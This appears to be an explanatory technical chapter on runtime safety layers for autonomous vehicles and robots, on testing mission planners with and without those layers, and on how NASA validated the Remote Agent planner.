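Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as "the vehicle never hits anything". If the vehicle violates it, an observer can see the violation at a particular moment. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the parcel eventually arrives". No observation of finite length can show that the vehicle has violated this requirement, because a vehicle that has stood at the kerb for a week might still deliver the parcel.

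The proof above establishes that the vehicle stays safe, not that it finishes its mission. Suppose the vehicle starts out parked and its checker rejects every command and always brakes. The fallback is safe because braking keeps a stationary vehicle stationary, and no bad command passes because the checker rejects them all. All three assumptions hold and every executed action is safe, but the vehicle never delivers its parcel. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) make the same point about their own safety theorem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, where they call safety alone trivial to achieve because the safety layer can reject everything.

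If the parcel must arrive by noon, delivery is a safety property in the strict sense, because an observer can see at noon whether the vehicle has failed. But if engineers included this deadline in S, the fallback would have to be able to deliver the parcel by noon from every state in S, and braking cannot do that. The proof can cover the mission only if the verified fallback can complete the mission by itself.

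A backup can sometimes protect a resource that the mission needs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proves that a small ground rover never runs out of power. Its backup planner sends it back to the last power station it visited, and its backup navigation guarantees that the return trip takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving that station. A rover that leaves with 100 units of energy must therefore turn back before it has used more than 50. The normal navigation software does not guarantee this, so the two backups have to take over together.

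The rover can always obey this rule and still never reach a target 60 units away. Phan and colleagues have a separate requirement for completing the mission, which is that the rover must visit all its targets within a set time. They call this "bounded liveness" and note that Simplex systems have not traditionally dealt with it.

### Safe but stuck

Two components can halt a mission even when both work as designed. Suppose a parked van blocks the delivery vehicle's lane. The planner proposes crossing the centre line to pass it, the checker rejects the plan because it has a rule against crossing, and the vehicle falls back to stopping. This is a *deadlock*, in which neither component does anything that would let the other continue. The vehicle stays behind the van until the van moves or a person intervenes.

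Designs that blend the two commands instead of choosing one can get stuck in a different way. If the planner commands 1 metre per second forward and the backup commands the same speed in reverse, an equal blend produces no motion. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation among the reasons blended control is hard to verify.

Control can also switch rapidly between the two layers. The planner accelerates towards the van, the checker brakes, and the planner accelerates again as soon as the vehicle is back inside the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this *chatter* can wear out the brakes and make the ride unpleasant. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, where the checker gives back control only when the vehicle is well inside the envelope.

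Hysteresis does not help with a planner that keeps proposing the same rejected command. If the planner receives no signal about the override, and the street looks the same afterwards, a deterministic planner will produce the same command again. Suppose the fallback is to reverse 1 metre and hand back control, and the planner then drives forward 1 metre. If each cycle takes four seconds, the vehicle goes back and forth 900 times an hour without leaving the envelope or getting closer to the address.

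Developers can have the safety layer report each rejection to the planner so that it looks for another route. Whether it finds one depends on the planner, and the safety proof is designed to hold without any assumptions about the planner. Some recent designs add a separate monitor that checks whether the mission is still feasible, but the basic proof does not require one.

### Returning control to the planner

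Classic Simplex specifies when the backup takes control, but Desai and colleagues argue that earlier systems generally lacked a principled and safe way to switch back to the primary controller. If a delivery vehicle's backup stops it and keeps control, the vehicle remains safe but does not complete the delivery.

SOTER adds a smaller "safer" set inside the safe set. The safe controller must bring the machine from anywhere in the safe set into this inner set within a finite time, and keep it there for at least Δ. The decision module then returns control to the planner. From the inner set, no sequence of commands can take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ, so the planner keeps control for at least a short while.

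The condition that the safe controller must reach the inner set is a liveness property, and Desai and colleagues note that their safety theorem does not need it. The condition guarantees that the planner gets control back, but not that the planner then does anything useful. The vehicle that reverses and advances 900 times an hour would meet this condition every time.

In SOTER's experiments, the planner-side software mostly used its time in control well. A drone flew between four points in an average of 10 seconds with its fast, unsafe controller, 24 seconds with the safe one, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. In 104 hours of simulation, the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. SOTER's battery protection is less favourable to the mission. When the charge runs low, the safe controller lands the drone, and the planner gets control back only at 85%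 charge. The drone therefore continues only if it lands near a charger or someone comes to recharge it.

#### Checking the backup during operation

SOTER and classic Simplex require engineers to verify the backup controller beforehand. In Black-Box Simplex, neither the planner nor the backup has to be correct. At each step, the planner proposes one command, and the backup proposes a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a safe state. For the delivery vehicle, the sequence might be "drive on for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop and stay there". A verified decision module checks whether the whole sequence is safe, including the last command repeated forever. If the check passes, the module stores the sequence and executes the first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

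The safety proof again works step by step. The vehicle starts with a stored sequence that is safe forever. The decision module replaces it only with another sequence that is safe forever, and the remainder of a safe sequence is also safe. The vehicle therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the planner and backup propose.

Control can return at the next step, because the decision module accepts a good sequence even if it has just rejected a bad one. If one check runs late, the delivery vehicle brakes for a tenth of a second and then drives on. This approach requires much more computation during operation and still depends on an accurate model.

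Mehmood and colleagues also prove a *transparency* theorem about how much the safety layer interferes with the planner. The vehicle executes every command from the planner if every command leaves some safe continuation, the backup finds one whenever it exists, and the decision module recognises every safe sequence. A backup that searches for a limited time may not meet the second condition. Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the safety layer will not obstruct the planner, which could still circle the block forever without finishing the mission.

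Their simulation of fifteen F-16 aircraft shows what the design can do when the controllers have a sensible goal. Imperfect neural networks had to steer the aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the safety layer, but with it all fifteen crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They moved in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

#### Altering commands instead of replacing them

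A *control barrier function* avoids the handover. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The safety layer allows only commands for which h falls no faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. As the machine approaches the boundary, h has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Among the allowed commands, the safety layer picks the one closest to the planner's.

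Suppose the delivery vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and its planner directly sets the speed v. With h = d − 2 and γ = 1 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ d − 2. If the planner commands a steady 5 metres per second, the vehicle keeps that speed until it is 7 metres from the obstacle. The filter then lowers the speed to 3 metres per second at 5 metres and 1 metre per second at 3 metres. If the obstacle moves away, the limit rises immediately. The planner stays in control throughout, so the safety layer never has to hand control back to it.

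The rule works only if the brakes can supply the deceleration it requires. Following v = d − 2 requires a deceleration numerically equal to the speed. The brakes provide at most 5 metres per second squared, which is just enough at 5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second, the vehicle would need 8 metres per second squared, so no available command satisfies the rule. Jäger and colleagues describe this *infeasibility* as a general risk of such filters when commands have physical limits, and add that constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is still an open problem.

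Hobbs and colleagues present these filters as a cure for chatter, because the altered command changes smoothly with the state. But Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both may be right, since a filter that responds smoothly to gradual changes can still react badly to noisy measurements.

A safety filter that changes each command as little as possible can still cause deadlock. For example, suppose a robot can move in any direction and its planner always steers it straight toward a goal behind a long wall. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall and keeps the part that points along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There, the whole command points into the wall, so the nearest safe command is zero and the robot stops permanently. To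 get the robot to the goal, the filter would have had to change the command more than safety required.

#### Choosing among several backups

Jäger and colleagues give the safety layer more than one verified controller. Their delivery robot has a slow backup that can recover from a wider range of states and a faster one with a smaller range. The safety layer passes the planner's command if at least one backup could recover from the resulting state. After an override, the safety layer may switch to another backup only if that one recovers faster, which limits the number of switches and prevents chatter. The planner gets control back when the robot enters a small region around its path where the active backup is certain to settle.

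The gain in simulation was modest. With both backups available, the planner could stray 0.44 metres from the path on average before an override, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow backup alone and 0.39 metres for the fast one. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average with both, compared with 2.8 seconds for the slow backup and 2.3 seconds for the fast one.

Combining backups also introduced a weakness on the real robot. With a look-ahead of ten periods, all three violations occurred when the backups were combined, and Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switching directly to the faster backup. They used a look-ahead of twelve periods for a final test with a learned planner on an urban track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and no override lasted much longer than a second. This is encouraging for mission continuation, but three runs are too few to give a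 good estimate of how often the planner would get stuck.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

All these designs assume that the safety layer has accurate information about where the obstacles are. *Certified Control* argues that a monitor for an autonomous car should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions). These requirements conflict in snow, for example, because LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that treats the reflections as obstacles stops the car unnecessarily, while one that filters them crudely may also remove a real obstacle. Filtering them well requires software that is harder to verify.

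In certified control, the main controller selects the sensor readings that support its proposed action, and the monitor checks only the certificate that the controller submits. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, by Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, gives the example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 100 metres behind the nearest vehicle. The controller proposes to speed up to 20 metres per second, which would increase the stopping distance from 10 to 40 metres. Its certificate contains the proposed speed, the current speed, the claimed distance to the vehicle ahead and a few LiDAR readings that support that distance. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. The monitor checks that the readings are genuine and recent, that they support the claimed distance, and that the car could still stop in time.

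In the snow example, the controller deletes the snowflakes and submits the remaining points as its certificate. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points cover the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If the controller had deleted an obstacle taller and wider than those gaps, it would have left a hole. When researchers made the controller of a one-tenth-scale car wrongly delete the reflections from plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. It accepted certificates when the researchers dropped confetti to imitate snow and the lane was clear.

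The researchers verified the monitor's 32 lines of code by hand. The controller has 2,162 lines, but 2,064 of them come from two general-purpose libraries, so the difference in size partly reflects the choice of tools. The monitor's check holds even if the controller's code is wrong. However, the check can miss a tall but very thin object, and if the laser pulses pass between the pipes on a trailer, the certificate may make the trailer seem further away than it is.

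The main drawback for the mission is that the planner must produce evidence as well as good commands. If a bug prevents it from assembling a valid certificate, the monitor blocks the action even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues defend this by arguing that a failed check generally means the main controller is broken and the car is "driving blind". They concede that braking can be dangerous, for instance with a truck close behind, and suggest giving the monitor some direct access to sensors so it can check whether intervening is safe.

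Some planners may be unable to supply such evidence. A few LiDAR points can show that a stretch of road is empty, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that any selection of pixels from a camera image could do the same. A single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands has no intermediate claims to justify, and *Certified Control* treats this as a basic limit of the approach. Such a planner might be capable of delivering every parcel without intervention, but certified control would not allow it to move.

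Even a suitable planner can briefly lack evidence, such as when a passing lorry hides the lane markings. The monitor checks each certificate separately, so even a brief gap is enough to trigger an override. *Certified Control* suggests accumulating evidence over successive images, which would let the car keep going but require a more complicated monitor.

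## Testing a mission planner apart from its safety layer

The safety proofs hold for any planner, so they don't show how good a particular one is. Engineers have to measure that by running the planner through many missions and counting how often it succeeds. The count depends on whether the safety layer can intervene during the test. If it can, it may correct some of the planner's most dangerous mistakes, and those missions can still count as successful deliveries.

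### Building a test campaign

Testers draw scenarios from the operational profile, so that common situations appear in the tests as often as they do in service. A scenario for the delivery vehicle might specify the address, the weather, the traffic and the positions of parked vans. Testers can include more uncommon scenarios than the profile calls for if they reweight the results afterwards. Suppose it rains on 10% of deliveries, but they run 500 missions in the dry and 500 in the rain. If the planner completes 98% of the dry missions and 80% of the wet ones, its expected success rate in service is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80%, or 96.2%. The raw average of 89% is too low because half the test missions were in the rain.

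A test also needs an *oracle*, a rule for deciding whether a run passed. Several routes may be equally good, so a planner's oracle must accept more than one answer. Koopman and Wagner suggest checking whether the final state falls within an acceptable "test pass" envelope. For the delivery vehicle, the envelope might include every run that leaves the parcel at the right door by noon without a collision.

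Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, score mission success and safety separately for a vehicle that has to explore survey areas and return to a recovery point with enough fuel. They convert measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, into passes and failures, then combine these into the two scores. A vehicle that turns back early can therefore pass on safety but fail on the mission. They add that some outcomes need an engineer's judgement, such as whether the vehicle was right to abandon the mission and return.

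Planners and their surroundings vary from run to run, so testers repeat each scenario. Mullins and colleagues simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle completed its mission safely in one run, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule in a third. Its route hardly changed between runs, but drift in its estimate of its own position made it miss a survey area or cross a forbidden one. The researchers concluded that the navigation was unreliable but the decision-making was stable, which they could not have learned from a single run.

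A success rate also needs a confidence interval. If the planner completes 180 of 200 independent missions, its success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Running each of the 200 scenarios ten times gives 2,000 runs, but they are not independent, because the planner tends to fail a hard scenario repeatedly. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the 2,000 runs give only as much information as 2,000/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 that is 364 runs, and for the same 90% success rate the interval is about ±3 percentage points, instead of the ±1.3 that 2,000 independent runs would give. New scenarios therefore usually narrow the interval more than extra repeats do.

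### Masking

Suppose the planner tries to turn across the path of an oncoming car. The safety layer brakes, the car passes, and the planner completes the turn and delivers the parcel a few seconds late. The test counts as a success, but the planner still has the defect. This effect, in which the safety layer turns a bad plan into a harmless pause or stop, is called *masking*. An unnecessary override can mislead testers in the opposite direction by stranding a vehicle whose planner would have completed the delivery.

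Testing a mission planner with its safety layer off shows what the planner does alone, including whether it corrects its own mistakes. Some runs will end in collisions, so testers normally do these tests in simulation.

A logging-only monitor runs the same checks as the safety layer but cannot change commands, so tests on public roads need a human driver ready to take over. The monitor logs a warning for each command it would have rejected, and testers compare the warnings with what happened next. If a collision follows a warning, the safety layer would have had a chance to prevent it. If nothing follows, the warning was probably a false alarm. A collision without a warning is a miss. Only the first warning in each run corresponds directly to an override, because an active safety layer would have braked at that point and changed the rest of the run.

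A monitor of this kind has to receive the planner's commands before the vehicle carries them out. According to ExecutiveGov, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory has developed a test tool called TACE that sits between a vehicle's autonomy software and its autopilot. TACE monitors the commands sent to the autopilot and passes the vehicle's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy software. It can also provide run-time assurance during the test.

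With both layers active, the test measures the complete vehicle, including how often the safety layer overrides the planner and how often the vehicle gets stuck. This test is closest to what customers will experience, but the safety layer can mask the planner's errors.

#### One planner, three scores

Suppose testers run the same 1,000 simulated deliveries in all three arrangements. In 900 of them, the checker flags no commands. The planner delivers 880 of these parcels correctly and takes 20 to the wrong address. In another 60, the checker flags a command, but the planner would deliver the parcel safely without intervention. In the remaining 40, the checker flags a command and the planner would hit something without intervention.

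When the checker is active, it prevents all 40 collisions. The vehicle recovers and delivers the parcel in 45 of the 60 false alarms and 25 of the 40 dangerous cases. In the other 30 missions it stops and stays stuck.

| Safety layer | Definition of success | Successful missions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Parcel delivered without a collision | 880 + 60 | 94% |
| Logging only | Parcel delivered without a warning | 880 | 88% |
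| Active | Parcel delivered without a collision | 880 + 45 + 25 | 95% |

The planner looks best with the safety layer active, but 25 of those 950 successes include a plan that would have caused a collision. Half of the 30 stuck vehicles had a dangerous planner command and half had a harmless one, which testers can't tell from these results alone. They can distinguish these cases in the logging-only runs, where they see how each of the 100 warnings turned out. Those runs also give some evidence about the checker. It warned of all 40 collisions, but by the 3/n bound its miss rate could still be about 7%.

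Using the same scenarios in each arrangement makes the comparison more precise. If the scores of 94% and 95% came from separate samples, the difference would be 1 point, give or take 2. Because the scenarios match, testers can count the missions whose outcome changed. Adding the checker turned 25 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures, which narrows the interval for the difference to between −0.2 and 2.2 points. The interval still includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the checker increases deliveries.

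In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) made paired comparisons of this kind on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A filter copied the exact state of the simulator and tested the planner's next ten actions. If it predicted a violation, it tested 15 other proposals from the same planner. If those were all unsafe, it tried two short fallback motions, such as lifting the arm.

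On the LIBERO-10 benchmark, one planner completed 88% of its tasks alone, but only 70.5% of its runs were free of violations such as pushing the wrong object. With the safety filter, 94% of runs were free of violations, but task success fell to 83%. Across 200 paired runs, the filter changed 50 from unsafe to safe and 3 from safe to unsafe. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points. The filter would have looked harmful if the test had reported only task success, and the safety results alone would not have shown the lost tasks.

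Runs can be hard to match even in simulation. In another set of tests, Bolla compared an active filter with one that ran without acting. The first decision was the same in both arms in only 107 of 150 pairs, and the analysis was limited to those 107 pairs.

### How accurate the simulator has to be

Results with the safety layer off are only as reliable as the simulator, and the delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested strayed much further in reality than in simulation. Bolla added known errors to the exact object positions that the filter normally read from the simulator, and the results suggest which kinds of error matter most.

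With a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter could still detect unsafe actions. Given one decision where the planner's preferred action was unsafe and another where it was safe, it rated the unsafe one as more dangerous about 95% of the time. It became much worse at choosing an alternative. When the preferred action was unsafe but other proposals were safe, it picked a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% with exact positions and 28% by chance. In complete runs, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the filter's safety gain on one benchmark and 34% on LIBERO-10.

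The median error alone predicted these losses poorly. One neural network estimated the positions of objects the robot should leave alone with a median error of 0.56 millimetres, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 millimetres. With these estimates, the filter kept 6.5 points less of its safety gain than with artificial errors of a similar median. Errors in physical properties also mattered, and on LIBERO-10 a 10% error in friction reduced the choice of safe actions more than a median position error of 9.42 millimetres did.

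These experiments measured only a filter rather than a whole test campaign, but they suggest that a slightly inaccurate simulator may estimate fairly well how often a planner gets into danger, but misidentify which of two similar plans is safe. Such a simulator could be good enough to reject a bad planner but not to compare two slightly different versions.

Learned monitors have a similar weakness. Bolla trained several neural networks to predict whether a proposed action would cause a violation. The best scored 0.864 at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given only the scene, without the proposed action, scored just as well. When the networks ranked different actions in the same scene, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. A logging-only monitor built this way would mostly record dangerous places and provide little information about which plans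 were bad. Better training data might help, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe actions.

The exact filter does not have this weakness, but it is too slow to use on a working robot. When the preferred action was unsafe, the filter took 5 to 8 seconds on average to choose another, while the robot executed each decision in a quarter of a second.

### Searching for failures

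When testers sample scenarios from the operational profile, they spend most of the testing time on missions that the planner handles easily. If the planner fails in one scenario in 10,000, they need about 10,000 runs to see one failure. Search methods find failures sooner because they use the results so far to choose the next scenario.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system could fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other vehicles. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that event's probability, and it receives a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely path to failure.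 For example, the delivery vehicle might hit a cyclist if a sensor glitch and a sudden swerve coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 100. That path scores ln(10⁻⁴), or −9.2, and ranks above a path that requires a one-in-a-million event, which scores −13.8.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. A failure is a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator was too complicated for the search to control every event directly, so the search chose the starting values of the random number generators instead. The search found several categories of near collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also compared ACAS X with the older TCAS, using a version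 of the method that tests a system against a baseline. The results supported ACAS X and became part of its certification case.

ACAS X resembles a safety layer more than a mission planner, but the method needs only a simulator and a definition of failure. For a mission planner, a developer could define failure as not delivering a parcel. The comparative version could then be used to look for missions that the old planner completes and an updated one does not.

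#### Where small changes matter

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory look for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that has to reach a goal and then a recovery point before its battery runs out. The vehicle turns back if its planner estimates that the remaining route is too long. The positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, vary within a 2-kilometre area, so six coordinates define a scenario.

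The search begins with some test runs and fits a statistical model to the results. For each untested scenario, the model predicts the score, how steeply the score changes nearby, and how uncertain the prediction is. The search then runs scenarios where the combination of slope and uncertainty is high, updates the model and repeats. A clustering program then groups the scenarios by outcome and finds close neighbours with different outcomes. For example, moving one obstacle slightly may turn a safe return into a collision. Comparing such neighbours helps engineers find out what went wrong.

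On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many samples as a method that spread them evenly. But it needed many more samples for functions with three inputs than for functions with two. A thorough search of a scenario with dozens of inputs could therefore require too many samples to be practical.

Random errors blur the boundary between passing and failing. When Mullins and colleagues added more drift to the underwater vehicle's navigation, this boundary widened until it filled the entire test space. Boundaries based on continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, stayed in place even when the vehicle drifted so much that it consistently missed its target.

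Continuous measurements also revealed more about the planner. Using pass/fail results, the search had paired two nearly identical routes, one of which just touched a forbidden area. That pair mainly shows where the test set the boundary between passing and failing. Using continuous measurements, the search found a pair in which the vehicle turned back at different times, which shows a change in the planner's decision.

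Engineers have also used the method on real vehicles. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* describes how naval test facilities used it to find conditions that trigger safety faults. Engineers validated the resulting field tests on hardware at the Keyport facility.

#### Why the search gives no failure rate

A search selects scenarios that are likely to be difficult, so the share that fail does not measure how often the planner would fail in ordinary operation. The boundary search puts nearly all its samples near boundaries, and the method in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) produces mostly challenging scenarios. If half of such tests fail, that may be due as much to how well the search finds difficult scenarios as to faults in the planner.

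Testers can estimate the failure rate in real missions if they know how their choice of scenarios differs from the operational profile. Suppose narrow gaps between vans occur in 1 of every 1,000 real missions, but testers devote half of 2,000 runs to them. The planner fails in 200 of the 1,000 narrow-gap runs and in 2 of the 1,000 ordinary ones, a raw failure rate of 10.1%. Weighting each result by how often that kind of mission occurs gives 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.2%, or about 0.22%. This correction is called *importance sampling*. Most of the corrected figure comes from the ordinary missions, where two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 200 narrow-gap failures hardly improve the estimate of the overall rate.

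An adaptive search makes the correction harder, because it changes its choice of scenarios after each round and may never test some regions. Rare-event simulation methods track the weights, and *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) cites a framework of this kind for autonomous vehicles. Adaptive stress testing calculates the probability of each path it finds, but the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all paths to failure, including those the search missed.

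### Planners trained with a safety filter

Developers often train planners with a safety filter switched on, because trial and error can otherwise wreck the machine. Testing such a planner with the filter off puts it in conditions it never met in training. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examined whether agents trained by reinforcement learning come to depend on the filter.

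The researchers trained 880 agents, using two learning algorithms, several kinds of filter and ten random seeds for each combination. They evaluated each agent 100 times, with and without the filter. In one task, the agent balanced a pendulum. In two others, it steered a spacecraft that started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and fell as the spacecraft got closer.

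The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one kind of filter, which switched to a backup controller when a simulation predicted danger. Some agents received a small penalty each time the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
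| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter they train with. Dependence varied with the random seed, so of two agents trained in the same way, one could become dependent and the other not. Penalising the filter's interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, were consistently among the best in tests with the filter off, though this kind of training is practical only where crashes do no harm. In the PPO experiments, agents trained with a filter and a penalty for its interventions often did better than those trained without a filter.

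*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains how a planner can come to depend on its safety filter. Suppose a vehicle in training proposes to approach a van once at 8 metres per second and once at 15, and the filter replaces both commands with the same safe speed. The outcomes are identical, so the planner gets no evidence that 15 is worse. The filter also keeps the vehicle away from near-collisions, so the planner never learns how to get out of them. In the paper's simulations of robots sharing a space, a standard agent trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter.

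Their remedy is to train the planner on the commands the robot actually executed, and to teach it what the filter would do in artificial near-collisions. Without the filter, robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. An earlier method that added safety to the reward led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes in the same scenes. The new method was less reliable when the robots received information about the whole scene, with collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

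Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a planner can take a robot past the safety boundary. Their filter uses a control barrier function, which lets the safety margin h shrink no faster than γh. If the planner without the filter exceeds that rate by at most ν, and the robot starts with h at zero or above, h never falls below −ν/γ. With γ = 1 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot can go at most 10 centimetres past the boundary, however long it drives. The proof applies to robots that set their speed directly, and the bound ν has to hold in every state they reach. Testers can calculate ν from the planner's commands without running the filter, so a logging-only monitor could record how far a command exceeds the allowed rate as well as whether it does.

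Other researchers see no need for the planner to work without its safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that agents may come to depend on the filter but argues that this is not a problem if it stays on in service. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, an agent that trains and operates with the same filter performs as well as one trained to respect the safety constraints. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the planner through the filter so that it can adapt to interventions, without adding a safety reward.

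The filter can improve the planner's performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to wait as long as possible between updates. When the researchers disabled the filter and its penalty on a simulated quadrotor, the average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and the aircraft became less stable.

These results are compatible with those of Hamilton and colleagues, because a planner and filter can work well together even if the planner does badly alone. If the filter fails, a planner that depends on it causes more accidents because it issues more dangerous commands. The optimality proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that the filter always keeps the machine in the safe set. For a planner trained with a filter, the score with both layers active better predicts how many parcels will arrive, while the score with the filter off better predicts what happens if the filter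 stops working.

### Model-checking the planner's decisions

Testing can only sample a planner's behaviour, but engineers may be able to verify part of the planner completely. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, propose separating the important choices from the rest of the mission layer and giving them to a *rational agent*, a program that has explicit reasons for what it does, expressed as beliefs, goals and plans. For the delivery vehicle, one plan might be "if the goal is to deliver a parcel, and the agent believes that the lane is blocked and another route exists, take the other route". Conventional control software then steers the vehicle.

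The agent is much easier to check than the steering because it rarely uses exact sensor values. It works mostly with yes-or-no facts supplied by other software, such as whether the battery is low or the lane is blocked. Ten such facts have 1,024 combinations, whereas the ten road users in the earlier example could be arranged in 10²⁰ ways. The agent's goals and unfinished plans add more states, but checking every state can still be feasible.

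In *model checking*, engineers write a requirement in formal logic, and a program explores every possible execution of the agent to see whether any violates it. Fisher and colleagues do not restrict what information the agent may receive from outside. Their checker runs the agent's actual code, so engineers do not need to build a separate model that might contain mistakes. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led to it.

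Testing a mission planner apart from its safety layer could address some of the ways a safe vehicle gets stuck. Engineers could require that whenever the safety layer rejects a plan to pass a parked van, the planner eventually chooses another plan or asks for help. A model checker could then find a planner that repeats the rejected plan forever, even if the situation is too rare to appear in road tests.

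The proof covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. It can show that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but the agent may be wrong about which actions are unsafe. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because no model of the real world is exact. They compare it to how we judge people, whom we consider safe if they competently use the information they have. They recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and tests in real surroundings for the hardware.

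That defence is stronger for safety than for the mission. If the camera misreads a house number, the agent can make every decision correctly and still take the parcel to the wrong address. Model checking can show that certain failures do not come from the agent's choices, but evaluators still need the success rate from sampled missions. It suits software with explicit goals and plans, such as NASA's Remote Agent. It cannot be applied in this form to a single neural network that turns images into steering commands, because the network has no stated beliefs or goals to check.

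## Flight records of spacecraft and rover planners

Engineers use simulation and model checking to predict how a planner will behave in service. NASA has tested several planners at length and then given them control of a spacecraft or rover. Their flight records show some of the faults that the tests missed.

### How NASA tested Remote Agent

Remote Agent was the first artificially intelligent program to control a NASA spacecraft. It ran the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or firing the ion engine. Its planner made a schedule, its executive program carried it out, and its diagnosis program inferred from the spacecraft's data whether each command had worked.

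Remote Agent's programs formed the mission layer. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the project protected the spacecraft from them. All communication between Remote Agent and the spacecraft passed through a manager in the ordinary flight software, and a single command from the ground or from the onboard fault protection could shut Remote Agent off. With these protections, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by issuing improper commands. To test the first risk, testers ran a script that used up those resources. To check for improper commands, engineers who knew the spacecraft's subsystems read the commands from normal runs, and a program checked those commands against the flight rules.

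The shut-off could not produce a good plan, so the planner needed its own tests. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, write that the planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by running out of time before finding any plan. To detect incorrect plans, testers wrote the requirements in formal logic and used a program to check each plan against them. Spacecraft experts reviewed the same requirements in English.

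The planner had billions of possible inputs. Smith and colleagues described each input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the time the spacecraft needed to turn, and chose a few values for most of them. One set of tests started from a normal case that already worked and changed one parameter at a time. Another set used *all-pairs testing*, which covers every combination of values for any two parameters. Twenty parameters with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, but the all-pairs set contained only 126 cases.

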